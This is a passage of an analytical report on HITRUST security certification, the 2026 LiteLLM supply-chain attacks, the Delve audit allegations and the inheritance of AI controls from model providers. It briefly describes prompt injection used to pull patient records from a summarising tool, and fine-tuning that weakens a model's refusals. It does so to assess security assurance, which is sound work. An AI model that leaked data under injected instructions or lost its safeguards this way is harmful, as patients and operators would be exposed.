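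HITRUST does not publish the share of healthcare organisations that it has certified. The 24.5% it reports is the share of its certificates that belong to healthcare organisations.

The calculation assumes that the 50 breaches are independent and that certified systems are as likely as others to hold enough records for a breach to make the list. Neither assumption is quite right. One attack on a shared supplier can lead to several entries on the portal, so there may be fewer than 50 separate events, which makes a clean result less surprising. If the biggest insurers and record-keepers are more likely to be certified, certified systems make up a larger share of those that could appear on the list than a count of organisations would suggest, and a clean result is stronger evidence that they fare better. If these organisations certify only some of their systems, the share is lower.

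HITRUST could learn more by checking all 710 breaches. If the certified share is 1%, about seven of them would fall in certified environments by chance alone, and the probability of finding none would be below one in 1,000. Finding only one or two would be strong evidence for the scheme.

### Quality review and returning customers

HITRUST has better evidence about the quality of its assessments. Its software runs more than 220 automated checks on every submission, and in 2025 it sent 14.2% of submissions back to the assessor. Its analysts then raise an average of 15.8 queries per r2 assessment. Its quality department also repeats a selection of the analysts' reviews each month, and in 2025 it found no concerns in 93% of those it repeated.

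These figures support HITRUST's criticism of schemes in which the assessing firm issues its own report. HITRUST notes that many of the firms whose work it corrects also write reports under those schemes, where no central reviewer would catch the same mistakes. But HITRUST does the checking itself, and the trends are ambiguous. The share of assessments that needed its most serious review fell from 11.8% in 2021 to 0.9% in 2025. HITRUST attributes this to steady improvements in its own quality processes, but a more lenient review would produce the same trend.

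Returning customers also have fewer corrective action plans.

| Certificate | Average plans per assessment, all customers | Average plans, returning customers |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| i1 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| r2 | 7.2 | 6.4 |

This is plausible evidence that companies fix what assessors find, especially since e1 and i1 holders have no interim assessment to prompt them. But companies that found the process hard may not have come back, which would make the returning group look better. The reduction for repeat r2 customers also seems to have shrunk, from 32% in HITRUST's 2025 report to 11% in its 2026 report, although the two reports may not have used the same method.

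Good reviews make it more likely that a certified company has the controls on the list, but they do not show how many breaches those controls prevent.

### What independent studies have found

Researchers have tested other certificates, with mixed results. An early case was TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites. Edelman's 2009 paper, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared certified and uncertified sites using safety ratings from the SiteAdvisor service. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that, in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of TRUSTe's certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

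Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. When a certifier does little checking, its seal appeals most to sites that have trouble earning trust in other ways. The difference persisted when he compared only complex commercial sites. BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's findings, replying that its process was rigorous, that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had to make changes first. This doesn't contradict Edelman's result, because a certifier can turn away some bad applicants and still attract more of them than it removes. HITRUST's figures on returned submissions can't rule out the same problem, although its assessments are far more demanding than a website seal.

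A strict security standard does little good if nobody enforces it. The payment card industry requires online shops to meet a standard, PCI DSS, and approved companies scan the shops for weaknesses. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested six of these scanning services. None fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and they certified merchants that still had major vulnerabilities. The researchers then scanned 1,203 online shops with their own tool and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them.

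Rahaman and colleagues measured whether certified systems actually met the standard, not whether they were breached. Outsiders could do the same for HITRUST's customers by testing a sample of their certified systems.

The most favourable evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme covering five basic technical controls. A company assesses itself and a certification body verifies the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's systems. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation* (2024) reports, based on 2022 data, that certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims than uncertified organisations with the same policy.

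This is a better comparison than HITRUST's because both groups had the same insurance, the insurer recorded the outcome, and a claim means the same thing for both. But the certified organisations still chose to apply. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had a certificate in early 2024 (just over 31,000 of more than 5 million). Most certified organisations in DSIT's evaluation thought they would have put the controls in place anyway, and the evaluators warn that such organisations may be "more predisposed to being cyber secure". However, 35% had first applied mainly because government contracts required it, so they are less self-selected.

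The UK government has been less cautious than its evaluators. In a speech for the tenth anniversary of Cyber Essentials, reproduced in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister said that a 92% reduction in insurance claims proved the scheme worked. A 2026 government press release gave the same 92% for "last year", so it may have reused an old figure. The minister also said that organisations have fewer incidents through their suppliers when they require those suppliers to be certified. In DSIT's survey, only 8% of certified organisations had noticed such a drop, and 57% found it too difficult to judge.

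Cyber Essentials, a short and mostly self-assessed scheme, also reports far fewer incidents among its members, which casts doubt on HITRUST's argument that reliable assurance needs long lists of requirements and close central review. Either a few basic controls prevent most common attacks, or careful companies sign up for certificates of all kinds. Both explanations could apply to HITRUST's figures.

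Certification to a broader standard does not guarantee that an organisation has basic security controls in place. DSIT's evaluators surveyed 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 certificates but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls.

There is stronger evidence that security controls prevent breaches than that certificates do. Companies often invest in security because they have just had a breach, so a simple comparison can make good controls look useless. Research on Israeli companies that corrects for this finds that adopting more controls makes a breach less likely. Accounting researchers have also linked better financial audits to fewer data breaches. SOC 2 has received much less attention. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* notes that surveys of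 audit research focus almost exclusively on financial statements.

### No separate figure for AI

HITRUST has published no breach rate for environments with its AI certificate. Readers could easily miss this because summaries of its research put an AI figure next to the general breach-free rate. TechIntelPro's *HITRUST Q1 2026 Report Highlights Surge in AI Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) lists the 97% coverage of AI attack techniques and the 99.62% breach-free rate in the same bulleted list. Only the second figure measures breaches, and it covers certificates of every kind.

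A separate breach rate for AI systems would not mean much yet, because the AI certificate's first full year was 2025. If 100 AI systems had been certified throughout that year and none had a breach, the true yearly rate could still be as high as 3%. HITRUST would need a year without a breach across almost 800 systems to be confident that their rate was below the 0.38% it reports for all certificates.

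HITRUST's definition of a breach also leaves out much of what can go wrong with an AI system. If an attacker uses prompt injection to extract patient records from the health-software vendor's summarising tool, HITRUST would count a breach. It would not count one if the tool left a drug allergy out of a summary, whether through an attack or by mistake, because no data would have leaked. Yet several of the AI threats HITRUST lists, such as tampering with a model, need not involve stolen data.

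## LiteLLM and Delve: a certified AI company breached in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets a program send requests to more than 100 AI models in the same format. Programmers and their automated systems download it about 3.4 million times a day, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026). The company that maintains it advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certifications, according to the news site TechInformed. The company had obtained them through Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for security audits.

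On 24 March 2026 attackers published two releases of LiteLLM that stole passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. A few days earlier, an anonymous writer had accused Delve of faking the evidence behind its customers' audits. Even if the evidence for LiteLLM's certifications was false, that may not be why the attack succeeded, because a genuine audit might not have examined the weakness that the attackers used.

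### How the attack worked

LiteLLM tested and published each release automatically. One step in the process ran Trivy, a free scanner that searches software for known security flaws. Attackers had already tampered with Trivy. LiteLLM's script always installed the newest version of the scanner, and JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that nothing in the process checked that it was genuine.

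The tampered scanner could read LiteLLM's publishing credentials. The attackers then uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, the public registry programmers use to install Python software. They did not need to change LiteLLM's source code. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy.

The malware collected cloud logins, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch, an outside company, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the malware to PyPI.

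Sources disagree about how long the releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, whereas Snyk's timeline shows that PyPI blocked them after about three hours. People usually download LiteLLM about 94,000 times in 40 minutes and 425,000 times in three hours, although many of them get older versions. Although it estimated 40 minutes, LiteLLM warned anyone who had installed or upgraded the package in the five hours or so after the first upload.

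The attack did not affect customers of LiteLLM's hosted service or users of its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software with fixed versions of its components. Australian police have since charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the attack.

### The accusations against Delve

DeepDelver (2026), who wrote *Delve* anonymously, works for a company that had used Delve. In December 2025 a few hundred Delve customers received an email saying that their audit reports had leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. DeepDelver and people at other customer companies then compared their experiences and studied the leaked documents.

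DeepDelver alleges that Delve supplied its customers with ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, three invented security incidents and ten standard risks, which customers could accept with a click. It also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that audit firms signed them without real testing. According to DeepDelver, more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months went to the same two audit firms.

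Delve denies this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It says that it does not issue audit reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and sign the opinions, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It describes the minutes and policies as templates for customers to correct, and argues that reports look alike because companies adopt the same standard controls.

The dispute is partly about what the draft reports contained. Delve says customers receive a draft to edit before the auditors test the controls. This could be harmless, because the company under audit normally writes the system description in a SOC 2 report, but a draft that already contained the auditor's conclusions would undermine the audit. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports the allegation that someone generated such conclusions before the period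 under audit had ended.

Delve became somewhat more apologetic in April, after the start-up investor Y Combinator parted ways with it. Its chief executive said the company "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. Delve offered a new network of auditors and free repeat audits, but still denied fraud. It blamed an attacker who, it said, had bought its service under false pretences and stolen internal data. If so, at least some of the leaked material came from Delve, although DeepDelver may have misread it.

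No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations by early December 2026. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü, in *ABD, 22 yaşındaki Selin'i konuşuyor!*, reported in March that the US Justice Department had opened an investigation, but it named no source. It also wrote that Delve's shares had lost much of their value, although Delve is not publicly traded. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* lists Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x among the customers moving to Delve's rivals.

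LiteLLM also left Delve. Six days after the attack, it announced that it would renew both credentials through Vanta, a competitor, and look for independent auditors (Dholakia, in *LiteLLM + Vanta*). The switch was not an admission that the old reports were false, and there is no public evidence of how LiteLLM's own auditor had worked.

### What a genuine audit would have checked

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), named three weaknesses that allowed the March attack and listed the controls they were adding. The last column of this table is a judgement about an ordinary SOC 2 or ISO 27001 assessment.

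| Weakness | Relevant control | Would an assessor have noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| All the steps, including the security scan, shared one environment | Run scans separately from publishing | Possibly, if the release system was in scope |
| Publishing credentials were long-lived, and any step could read them | Issue short-lived credentials to the publishing step only | Quite likely to ask who holds credentials, less likely to ask which programs can read them |
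| The script installed the newest Trivy automatically | Use an exact, verified version and wait before upgrading | Unlikely, unless the company had listed this as a control |

The SOC 2 criteria are fairly general, and a company chooses its own controls to meet them. It could therefore satisfy them with sensible rules for staff accounts and never mention the scanner. ISO 27001's reference list does include supply chain security and the separation of development from production, but a company can exclude controls with a justification.

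The attackers got in through Trivy, a scanner that an auditor might have counted in LiteLLM's favour. Scanning software for known flaws is a common control, and a record of regular scans is good evidence that the control is operating.

If LiteLLM's report covered only the company's hosted service, it could have been accurate, because the attack did not reach that service. But a customer who installed the free package from PyPI would then have been relying on a report that did not cover it.

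Even flawless code would not have protected LiteLLM's users in March, because the attackers did not need a flaw in it. Buyers should still want the software reviewed, and a SOC 2 report does not replace that work. After March, LiteLLM hired the security firm Veria Labs to examine its product and fixed flaws that independent researchers had reported, at least one of them critical (Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Update*).

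### A second attack, after a new audit

On 8 September LiteLLM announced a new SOC 2 Type 2 report, which it described as "validated by an independent auditor" (LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*). Six weeks later, attackers published another malicious release. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, reconstruct what happened:

1. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The team removed the file and realised that it had to cancel the exposed keys, but it never cancelled this one.
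2. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool, and found a login token with full control of LiteLLM's code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software.
3. The attacker used that access to steal the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to point the release system at a malicious copy of LiteLLM. The rules on approving changes blocked the attempt, so the attacker switched them off with the first token.
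5. On 21 October the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The last step would normally have required a special account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster. Jensen and Wang point out that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

The malicious version stayed on PyPI for almost two hours and had about 49,000 downloads, according to figures from the security firm Wiz in Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026). This time the public Docker images also carried the malware. Digital signatures, one of the improvements after March, did not help because LiteLLM's own system had signed the release (LiteLLM, 2026). The build records contained a clue, an extra hyphen in the name of the source repository, as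 Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) notes.

The October attack is better evidence than the March one about the limits of a genuine audit, since nobody appears to have accused the new auditor of wrongdoing. It is not conclusive, because cancelling an exposed key is a basic security control, and an auditor who sampled LiteLLM's incidents might have found that one key was still active. That would depend on whether the audit covered the period after 27 May and included the experimental tool. The auditor could not have found the relaxed approval rule, which came after the report.

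LiteLLM has continued to bring in outsiders, announcing in November that Trail of Bits, the firm where Khlaaf wrote her paper on safety assessments, had helped strengthen its software (LiteLLM (2026)). As of late November, it listed a SOC 2 Type 2 report as its only audit or certification and did not mention ISO 27001 (LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security*).

### Mercor and other users

The best-known victim of the March attack is Mercor, a $10 billion company that recruits experts to help train AI models. Mercor told TechCrunch that an exploit linked to LiteLLM had affected it. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that TechCrunch reviewed a sample of the allegedly stolen data, which included references to Slack messages and videos that seemed to show Mercor's AI systems talking to its workers.

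By 23 April Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits. The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor strongly disputes the claims and says it acted quickly to remedy the breach. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated (PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026)).

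Mercor was probably one of many. In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, says only that the releases may have exposed these organisations' credentials. A domain in the archive doesn't prove that anyone broke into the company that owns it.

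Most users could have learned little from LiteLLM's credentials. TechInformed found that the reports were available on request to enterprise customers, so someone who used the free package might see the claim of certification but not the evidence. Other users did not know they had LiteLLM, because another program had installed it. Mercor's contractors had no reason to ask about the security of a tool that their employer's software used.

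An enterprise customer could have checked which system and period the report covered, and whether the auditor had tested the release process. They could also have looked up the auditor. But they would have struggled to detect the copying that DeepDelver alleges, because the similarities became obvious only when a leak let people compare many companies' reports. Users could protect themselves better by installing only a specific, checked version of LiteLLM and keeping valuable credentials off the machines that install new software.

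### Who pays the auditor

A company that needs a SOC 2 report chooses and pays its auditor. It usually wants a clean report soon, because a customer is waiting for one. Delve's sales pitch was that companies "prove compliance faster, close deals quicker".

DeepDelver says that Delve first quoted DeepDelver's company $15,000 and came down to $13,000 on the sales call. When Delve realised that the company was serious about going to a competitor, it cut the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the penetration test, that would be $30 an hour, with nothing left for the two audits. The company accepted the offer and adopted policies that it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. It then won business with a web page that listed security measures it had not taken.

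Buyers could discourage this by reading the reports, but Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing* argues that almost nobody does. If so, a careless audit helps a supplier win the same contracts as a careful one, and is cheaper. Oliver similarly complains in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that SOC 2 has become "a checkbox exercise".

Software platforms add another conflict of interest when they recommend auditors. An auditor who fails a client normally risks losing only that client, but one who depends on a platform for referrals could lose hundreds of clients by being strict.

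Established auditors reply that the allegations describe an extreme case. Coalfire's *Fraudulent GRC Allegations* says other compliance platforms are very good at automating parts of the work, but recommends closer scrutiny of the cheap end of the market, where platforms sell software and audits together. Coalfire sells assessments and would benefit if buyers became suspicious of cheap ones. Corporate Compliance Insights similarly argues that a proper SOC 2 audit was slow and expensive because the auditors examined the controls in detail.

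The profession's rules already forbid what DeepDelver describes. An auditor must be independent, design the tests and reach the conclusions personally. Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they audit, and people still find their work useful. So the allegations, if true, may show weak enforcement rather than a bad design in SOC 2. But the allegations became public through a leak and a dissatisfied customer, not through the profession's own checks.

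HITRUST centrally reviews every submission before it issues a certificate, so copied evidence should be easier to spot. But HITRUST also takes fees from the companies it certifies, and a reviewer could miss a convincing forgery. Central review would not have helped with the Trivy scanner unless the standard required companies to verify such tools and the assessment covered the release system.

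## Inheriting controls from a model provider under HITRUST

A company that builds its product on someone else's AI model is in much the same position as LiteLLM's users, who relied on a release system they could not inspect. HITRUST lets such a company inherit a supplier's assessment results, which saves a lot of work when the supplier runs a data centre but much less when it supplies an AI model. HITRUST classes only 4 of its 44 AI requirements as fully inheritable, and as of early December 2026 no large cloud or model company appears to have announced that its customers can inherit any of them.

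### How a result reaches the customer

Inheritance takes place inside HITRUST's assessment software. According to HITRUST's *External Inheritance*, a supplier has to publish its assessment and approve each customer's request before the customer can see the scores. The whole process has five steps:

1. An outside assessor scores the provider's controls, and HITRUST reviews the assessment and issues a report.
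2. The provider joins the inheritance programme by publishing the finished assessment in the software.
3. The customer creates a request for each requirement it wants to inherit, states how much of the work the provider does, and submits the request.
4. The provider approves or rejects the request.
5. The customer applies the approved result. The provider's score then enters the customer's assessment, along with the comments that go with it.

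According to HITRUST's *Why use inheritance instead of other methods of control reliance*, the customer must finish all this within the 90 days allowed for fieldwork. If the provider has not replied after ten business days, the customer can ask HITRUST to step in.

AWS uses its shared responsibility matrix to approve or reject each request. This table shows whether the supplier, the customer or both must act on each control. HITRUST offers a general matrix and 15 for particular suppliers, including all the major cloud companies.

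A provider can pass on only what its own assessment contained. For AI, HITRUST's *Shared responsibility for… AI?* requires the provider to take part in the inheritance programme and to have a published assessment that includes the AI requirements. A request to inherit a requirement that the assessment lacks will fail. The requirement may be missing because the provider used a version of the HITRUST CSF that did not yet include it, or because the provider never selected the option that adds it.

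A customer does not inherit controls simply by renting a certified company's servers. AWS's *HITRUST CSF* requires customers to use only the services that HITRUST has certified and to apply the controls in the matrix. Microsoft says that using its Azure cloud does not make an organisation HITRUST compliant.

### What enters the customer's assessment

The customer gives each request a weight, which is 100% if the provider does all the work behind a requirement. If the two companies share the work, the customer must determine the provider's percentage and be able to justify it. The customer then earns the rest of the score through its own controls.

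The provider's type of assessment also limits what a customer can inherit. An e1 or i1 assessor scores only whether a control is implemented, so a customer taking an r2 can inherit that score but must show its own written policies and procedures. For example, if a model provider added the AI requirements to an e1, a customer taking an r2 with an ai2 could inherit only the implementation scores for those requirements.

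Customers can also inherit a "not applicable" result. If the provider's assessor decided that a requirement did not apply to the provider, and the customer inherits that result in full, the requirement drops out of the customer's average for that subject area. This is harmless when the requirement is irrelevant to both companies, but a customer should check that the provider's reason also applies to its own product.

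HITRUST is inconsistent on whether the provider must be certified. In one answer, it says customers can inherit from "validated only" assessments, which fell short of certification. In another, it says inheritance is impossible if the provider is not certified or its certificate has lapsed. The first rule would be defensible, since a company that fails overall may still do some things well. But a buyer might be wrong to assume that every inherited score came from a certified provider.

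When a customer inherits a HITRUST requirement from its model provider, nobody repeats the provider's tests, and reviewers look only at the decision to inherit. *What is HITRUST inheritance and what are its benefits?*, by Wipfli, a firm that advises on these assessments, explains that once the customer has decided it can inherit a requirement, "no one has to validate the quality of testing performed".

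Inheriting controls is efficient, and HITRUST has already reviewed the provider's assessment, but a single mistake can affect many customers. By autumn 2023 Microsoft had reviewed more than 23,450 inheritance requests from Azure customers. If an assessor had wrongly passed one of Azure's controls, every customer that inherited the result would have had the same error in its assessment, and none of their assessors would have had a reason to look for it.

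### Seven types of responsibility

HITRUST sorts the AI requirements by who has to do the work. It distinguishes the model's creator, which trains the model, from the platform provider, which runs it and lets other companies use it. One company can fill both roles.

| Type | Who does the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI.NI.a (not inheritable) | The application provider alone | Designing the application so that humans can intervene |
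| AI.NI.b (not inheritable) | Both companies, separately | Assigning roles and responsibilities for AI systems |
| AI.NI.c (not inheritable) | Both companies, together | Agreeing AI security terms in a contract |
| AI.PI.a (partially inheritable) | Each company, on its own part of the system | Logging inputs and outputs |
| AI.FI.a (fully inheritable) | The model's creator | Taking extra measures with the training data to make the model more robust |
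| AI.FI.b (fully inheritable) | The platform provider | Restricting access to the model |
| AI.FI.c (fully inheritable) | The platform provider, the model's creator or both | Keeping data for training, tuning and retrieval to a minimum |

Under both AI.PI.a and AI.NI.b, the model provider and the customer work independently. The customer gets some credit for the provider's work under AI.PI.a because that work protects part of the customer's system. Under AI.NI.b, the provider's work protects only the provider. For example, a provider that has put someone in charge of AI security has not done so for its customers.

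HITRUST places three of its most important requirements under AI.NI.b: listing the AI threats a system faces, threat modelling, and security testing such as red teaming. An application provider therefore can't meet the red-teaming requirement by citing the model company's tests. This rule is sensible because a model company can test how its model responds to hostile text, but it can't know what the application will connect the model to or whose text the model will read.

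### What the 57% leaves out

HITRUST correctly advertises that 57% of the AI requirements (25 of 44) are at least partially inheritable, but only 4 are fully inheritable. A customer still has work to do on the other 40 (91%), of which 21 are partially inheritable and 19 can't be inherited at all.

For cloud hosting, by contrast, HITRUST's *Shared Responsibility and Inheritance Program* puts the inheritable share of an ordinary assessment at up to 70–85% for customers of participating cloud companies, and Microsoft puts it at up to 75% for Azure. These figures may include requirements that are only partially inheritable, so customers probably do more of the work themselves than the figures suggest. Even so, a company used to inheriting most of its ordinary security controls could easily expect too much from the AI programme.

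A company can't earn the AI certificate through inheritance alone. If it received full marks on all 25 inheritable requirements and zero on the other 19, its average would be 57, below the pass marks of 83 for an ai1 and 62 for an ai2.

Inheriting controls makes passing easier. Suppose a company taking an ai1 inherits full marks on the 4 fully inheritable requirements and gives the provider, also with full marks, a 50% weight on 21 others. The company would then need to average about 75 on its own work to reach 83 overall. A buyer who wants to know how well the company itself performs should ask for its scores on the requirements it did not inherit.

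### What the health-software vendor can inherit

The vendor of the patient-summary tool needs to meet all 44 requirements. In this example, the company hosting the tool's model also created the model, has passed the AI requirements and has published the result.

The vendor can inherit the host's score for training-data measures because it could not have influenced the training. HITRUST similarly says that a vendor using OpenAI's model to summarise online reviews would probably want to inherit several controls from OpenAI, including the security of the training data. The vendor can also inherit the host's restrictions on who can access the model itself.

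The host and the vendor share responsibility for logging. The host can record the requests that reach its model, but only the vendor knows which doctor asked for a summary and which notes the tool fetched. If the vendor gives the host's score a weight of 50%, a host score of 100 and a vendor score of 50 combine to 75. With a weight of 80%, the same scores combine to 90. The vendor chooses the weight, so its assessor needs to examine that choice carefully.

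The vendor has to do these things itself:

- list the AI threats to the tool and model how an attacker might exploit them
- carry out red teaming or another security test on the tool
- put a person in charge of the tool and accountable for what it produces
- design the tool so that doctors can intervene
- agree security terms with the host, which must sign them too

Some of the requirements that HITRUST calls fully inheritable may not be fully inheritable for this vendor. HITRUST puts data minimization in that group, including for data used in retrieval-augmented generation. But the vendor's tool determines how much of a patient's history to send with each request, and the host can't reduce it. HITRUST allows for this by noting, under each of the three fully inheritable types, that only some elements may apply, depending on how the system works. The vendor may therefore have three or fewer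 requirements that need no work.

Inheritance gets harder if different companies create and host the model. Amazon Bedrock, for example, is an AWS service that gives customers access to models from several developers. The vendor could ask AWS for a result on access to the model, but AWS can't vouch for the training data of a model it did not train. The vendor would have to inherit the training data result from the developer, which might not have a HITRUST assessment at all. An r2 assessor would still have to score the requirement. HITRUST lets assessors rely on other kinds of report, but warns that these often lack the detail needed for scoring.

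If the vendor downloaded an open model and ran it on its own servers, it would also become the platform provider. It would then have to restrict access to the model, and might have nobody to inherit the training-data measures from.

### Who offers inheritable AI results

HITRUST's 57% figure depends on cloud and AI companies adding the AI requirements to their own assessments, which they had not done when HITRUST published it. No certificate based on a version of the CSF before 11.4.0 can contain those requirements.

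Microsoft announced a certificate for Azure in 2023. The AWS security blog reports AWS's 2023 certificate, and Weech reports the next one in *170 AWS services achieve HITRUST certification*. *177 AWS services achieve HITRUST certification* (AWS News Feed, 2025) lists the version used for the 2025 certificate.

| Certificate | Version of the CSF | Services covered | AI requirements available in that version? |
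|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, 2023 | 11.0.1 | 162, plus 115 in the government cloud | No |
| AWS, 2023 | 11.0.1 | 161 | No |
| AWS, 2024 | 11.2 | 170 | No |
| AWS, 2025 | 11.5.1 | 177 | Yes, as an option |

AWS could therefore have included the AI requirements in 2025, but its announcement does not mention them. Azure's 2023 r2 certificate has expired, so Microsoft must have replaced it if Azure is still certified. Microsoft may also have added the AI requirements since 2023 without publicising it. A customer can find out most reliably by asking the provider for its current responsibility matrix and checking it for the AI requirements.

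The existing certificates still help companies that build AI products. AWS first included Bedrock in its 2024 certificate, and HITRUST noted that year that the world's largest cloud and AI providers already held r2 certificates covering their AI computing equipment and platforms. A vendor that uses Bedrock can inherit ordinary controls from AWS, such as those on AWS's buildings and networks. These count towards the underlying e1, i1 or r2 but not towards the 44 AI requirements.

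A provider's HITRUST certification may not cover its newer services. AWS says in *Compliance validation for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* that it has completed an internal assessment of AgentCore, a service companies use to run AI agents, against HITRUST and many other schemes. Outside auditors will test the service in their next audit cycles. Until they do, customers have AWS's own assessment but no validated score to inherit.

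A certificate can cover an AI service but leave out some of the models that customers reach through it, so a customer should also look for exclusions. In January 2026, AWS listed Bedrock among the services covered by C5, a German government standard for cloud security, but excluded Bedrock Marketplace, a catalogue of additional models. The HITRUST certificate may have a different scope.

Microsoft announced that its third-party ISO/IEC 42001 certificate explicitly covers the AI models in Azure AI Foundry, including those from OpenAI. A customer can't inherit that result in a HITRUST assessment.

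The standalone AI certificate that HITRUST introduced in May 2026 might be the quickest way for a model company to have its AI controls assessed. However, HITRUST's published rules list only the e1, i1 and r2 as assessments that customers can inherit from. The rules may be out of date, but a model company that wants its customers to inherit its controls should check with HITRUST before choosing the standalone certificate.

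### The case for inheritance

The best argument for inheritance is that customers cannot carry out some controls themselves. Only the company that trains a model can remove poisoned examples from the training data, and it is unlikely to let hundreds of customers' assessors inspect that data. Inheritance lets all of those customers reuse one good assessment, which is better than their only other options, leaving the control out or accepting the company's word for it.

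HITRUST also argues that inheritance helps small organisations, such as rural health systems, that need the same protection as large ones but have less money. A clinic's software vendor with ten employees can't guard a data centre as well as Amazon does. If it rents space in Amazon's, it benefits from Amazon's guards, and inheritance lets it show this to its customers cheaply.

Customers evidently find inheritance useful. In 2025, 69.7% of HITRUST's validated assessments used it, up from 64.1% the year before. HITRUST also compared how many hours assessors spent on assessments with and without inheritance:

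| Assessment | Reduction in assessor hours with inheritance |
|---|---|
| i1 | 35.5% |
| r2 | 19.6% |
| e1 | 2.4% |
| All types | 11.4% |

These figures come from the main text of HITRUST's 2026 trust report, whose summary gives slightly different numbers. The comparison doesn't prove that inheritance caused the savings, because companies that inherit a lot may have simpler systems, with nearly everything in the cloud. If the figures are right, the health-software vendor, which chose an e1, would save almost nothing. On an e1 that took an assessor 100 hours, a 2.4% saving is 2.4 hours. HITRUST has not published a separate figure for the AI requirements.

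Inheritance may matter more for its effect on what assessments include than for the time it saves. HITRUST credits it with making full coverage of suppliers practical. A company that can get a supplier's score by submitting a request has less reason to exclude that supplier from its assessment.

### When the model changes

An inherited score is evidence that the provider was carrying out a control when its assessor checked. For many controls, this is all the customer needs. Data centre locks work equally well whichever customer's software runs inside, and the same is largely true of encryption and limits on who can reach a model.

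Training-data measures are different because they are meant to give the model a property, such as resistance to poisoned data or misleading inputs. The customer inherits a score for the provider's work on the data, but the customer's protection depends on that property, which can change after the assessment.

Many companies fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Suppose a health-software vendor tunes its model on 5,000 summaries that doctors have corrected. This changes the model's parameters, so the tuned model is not exactly the one the provider protected and tested. Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests even when the new examples are harmless, because it changes the same parameters that produce those refusals. The provider's score for its original training data would still be accurate, but a buyer could learn little from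 it about how the tuned model resists attack.

The inheritance weight doesn't solve this problem. The vendor should reduce the weight to reflect its own work on the tuning data, but the weight measures only how much of the work each party did. Even if the provider did 99% of the work on the data, the vendor's 1% could still undo some of the benefit.

**New versions.** The provider may replace the model with a newer one trained on different data. If its staff followed the same procedures, the old score is still a reasonable guide to how they work, but it is weaker evidence about the new model, which no assessor had seen. The scheme's best protection here is probably the tests that the vendor must run before deploying a new model, but the vendor has to know that the model has changed.

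A vendor whose tool summarises patients' notes may later let it send messages to patients too. HITRUST warns that connecting a model to agents and plugins can give it too much power to act and extends the system's security boundary. This change would not lower any of the scores the vendor inherits from the model provider, because the provider is doing the same things as before.

Doctors who like the tool may start using it in an emergency department, where they have less time to check a summary. The model and the controls would be the same, but an omitted allergy would be more dangerous. This is why Khlaaf asks for safety assessments of one intended use at a time.

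Timing makes all this worse. Large model companies release new models several times a year, while a certificate lasts one or two years. Because the vendor's certificate starts later than the provider's, an inherited result can remain in use after the provider's certificate expires. Suppose a provider earns an r2 in January 2026 and the vendor inherits from it in December 2027, just before that certificate expires. If the vendor earns an e1, the provider's result will be almost three years old when the e1 expires in late 2028. If the vendor earns an r2, the result will be almost four years old when the vendor's certificate expires.

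AWS announced a new HITRUST certificate in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, so its customers can usually inherit a fairly recent result. A model provider that had its AI controls assessed only every two years would give its customers much older evidence.

The vendor can reduce the risk by asking the host to agree in their contract to name the model version that the assessor saw, give notice before changing the model, and keep the old version available while the vendor tests the new one. The clinic could ask the vendor which model version its certificate relied on and whether the tool still uses it.

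### Two other ways to divide responsibility

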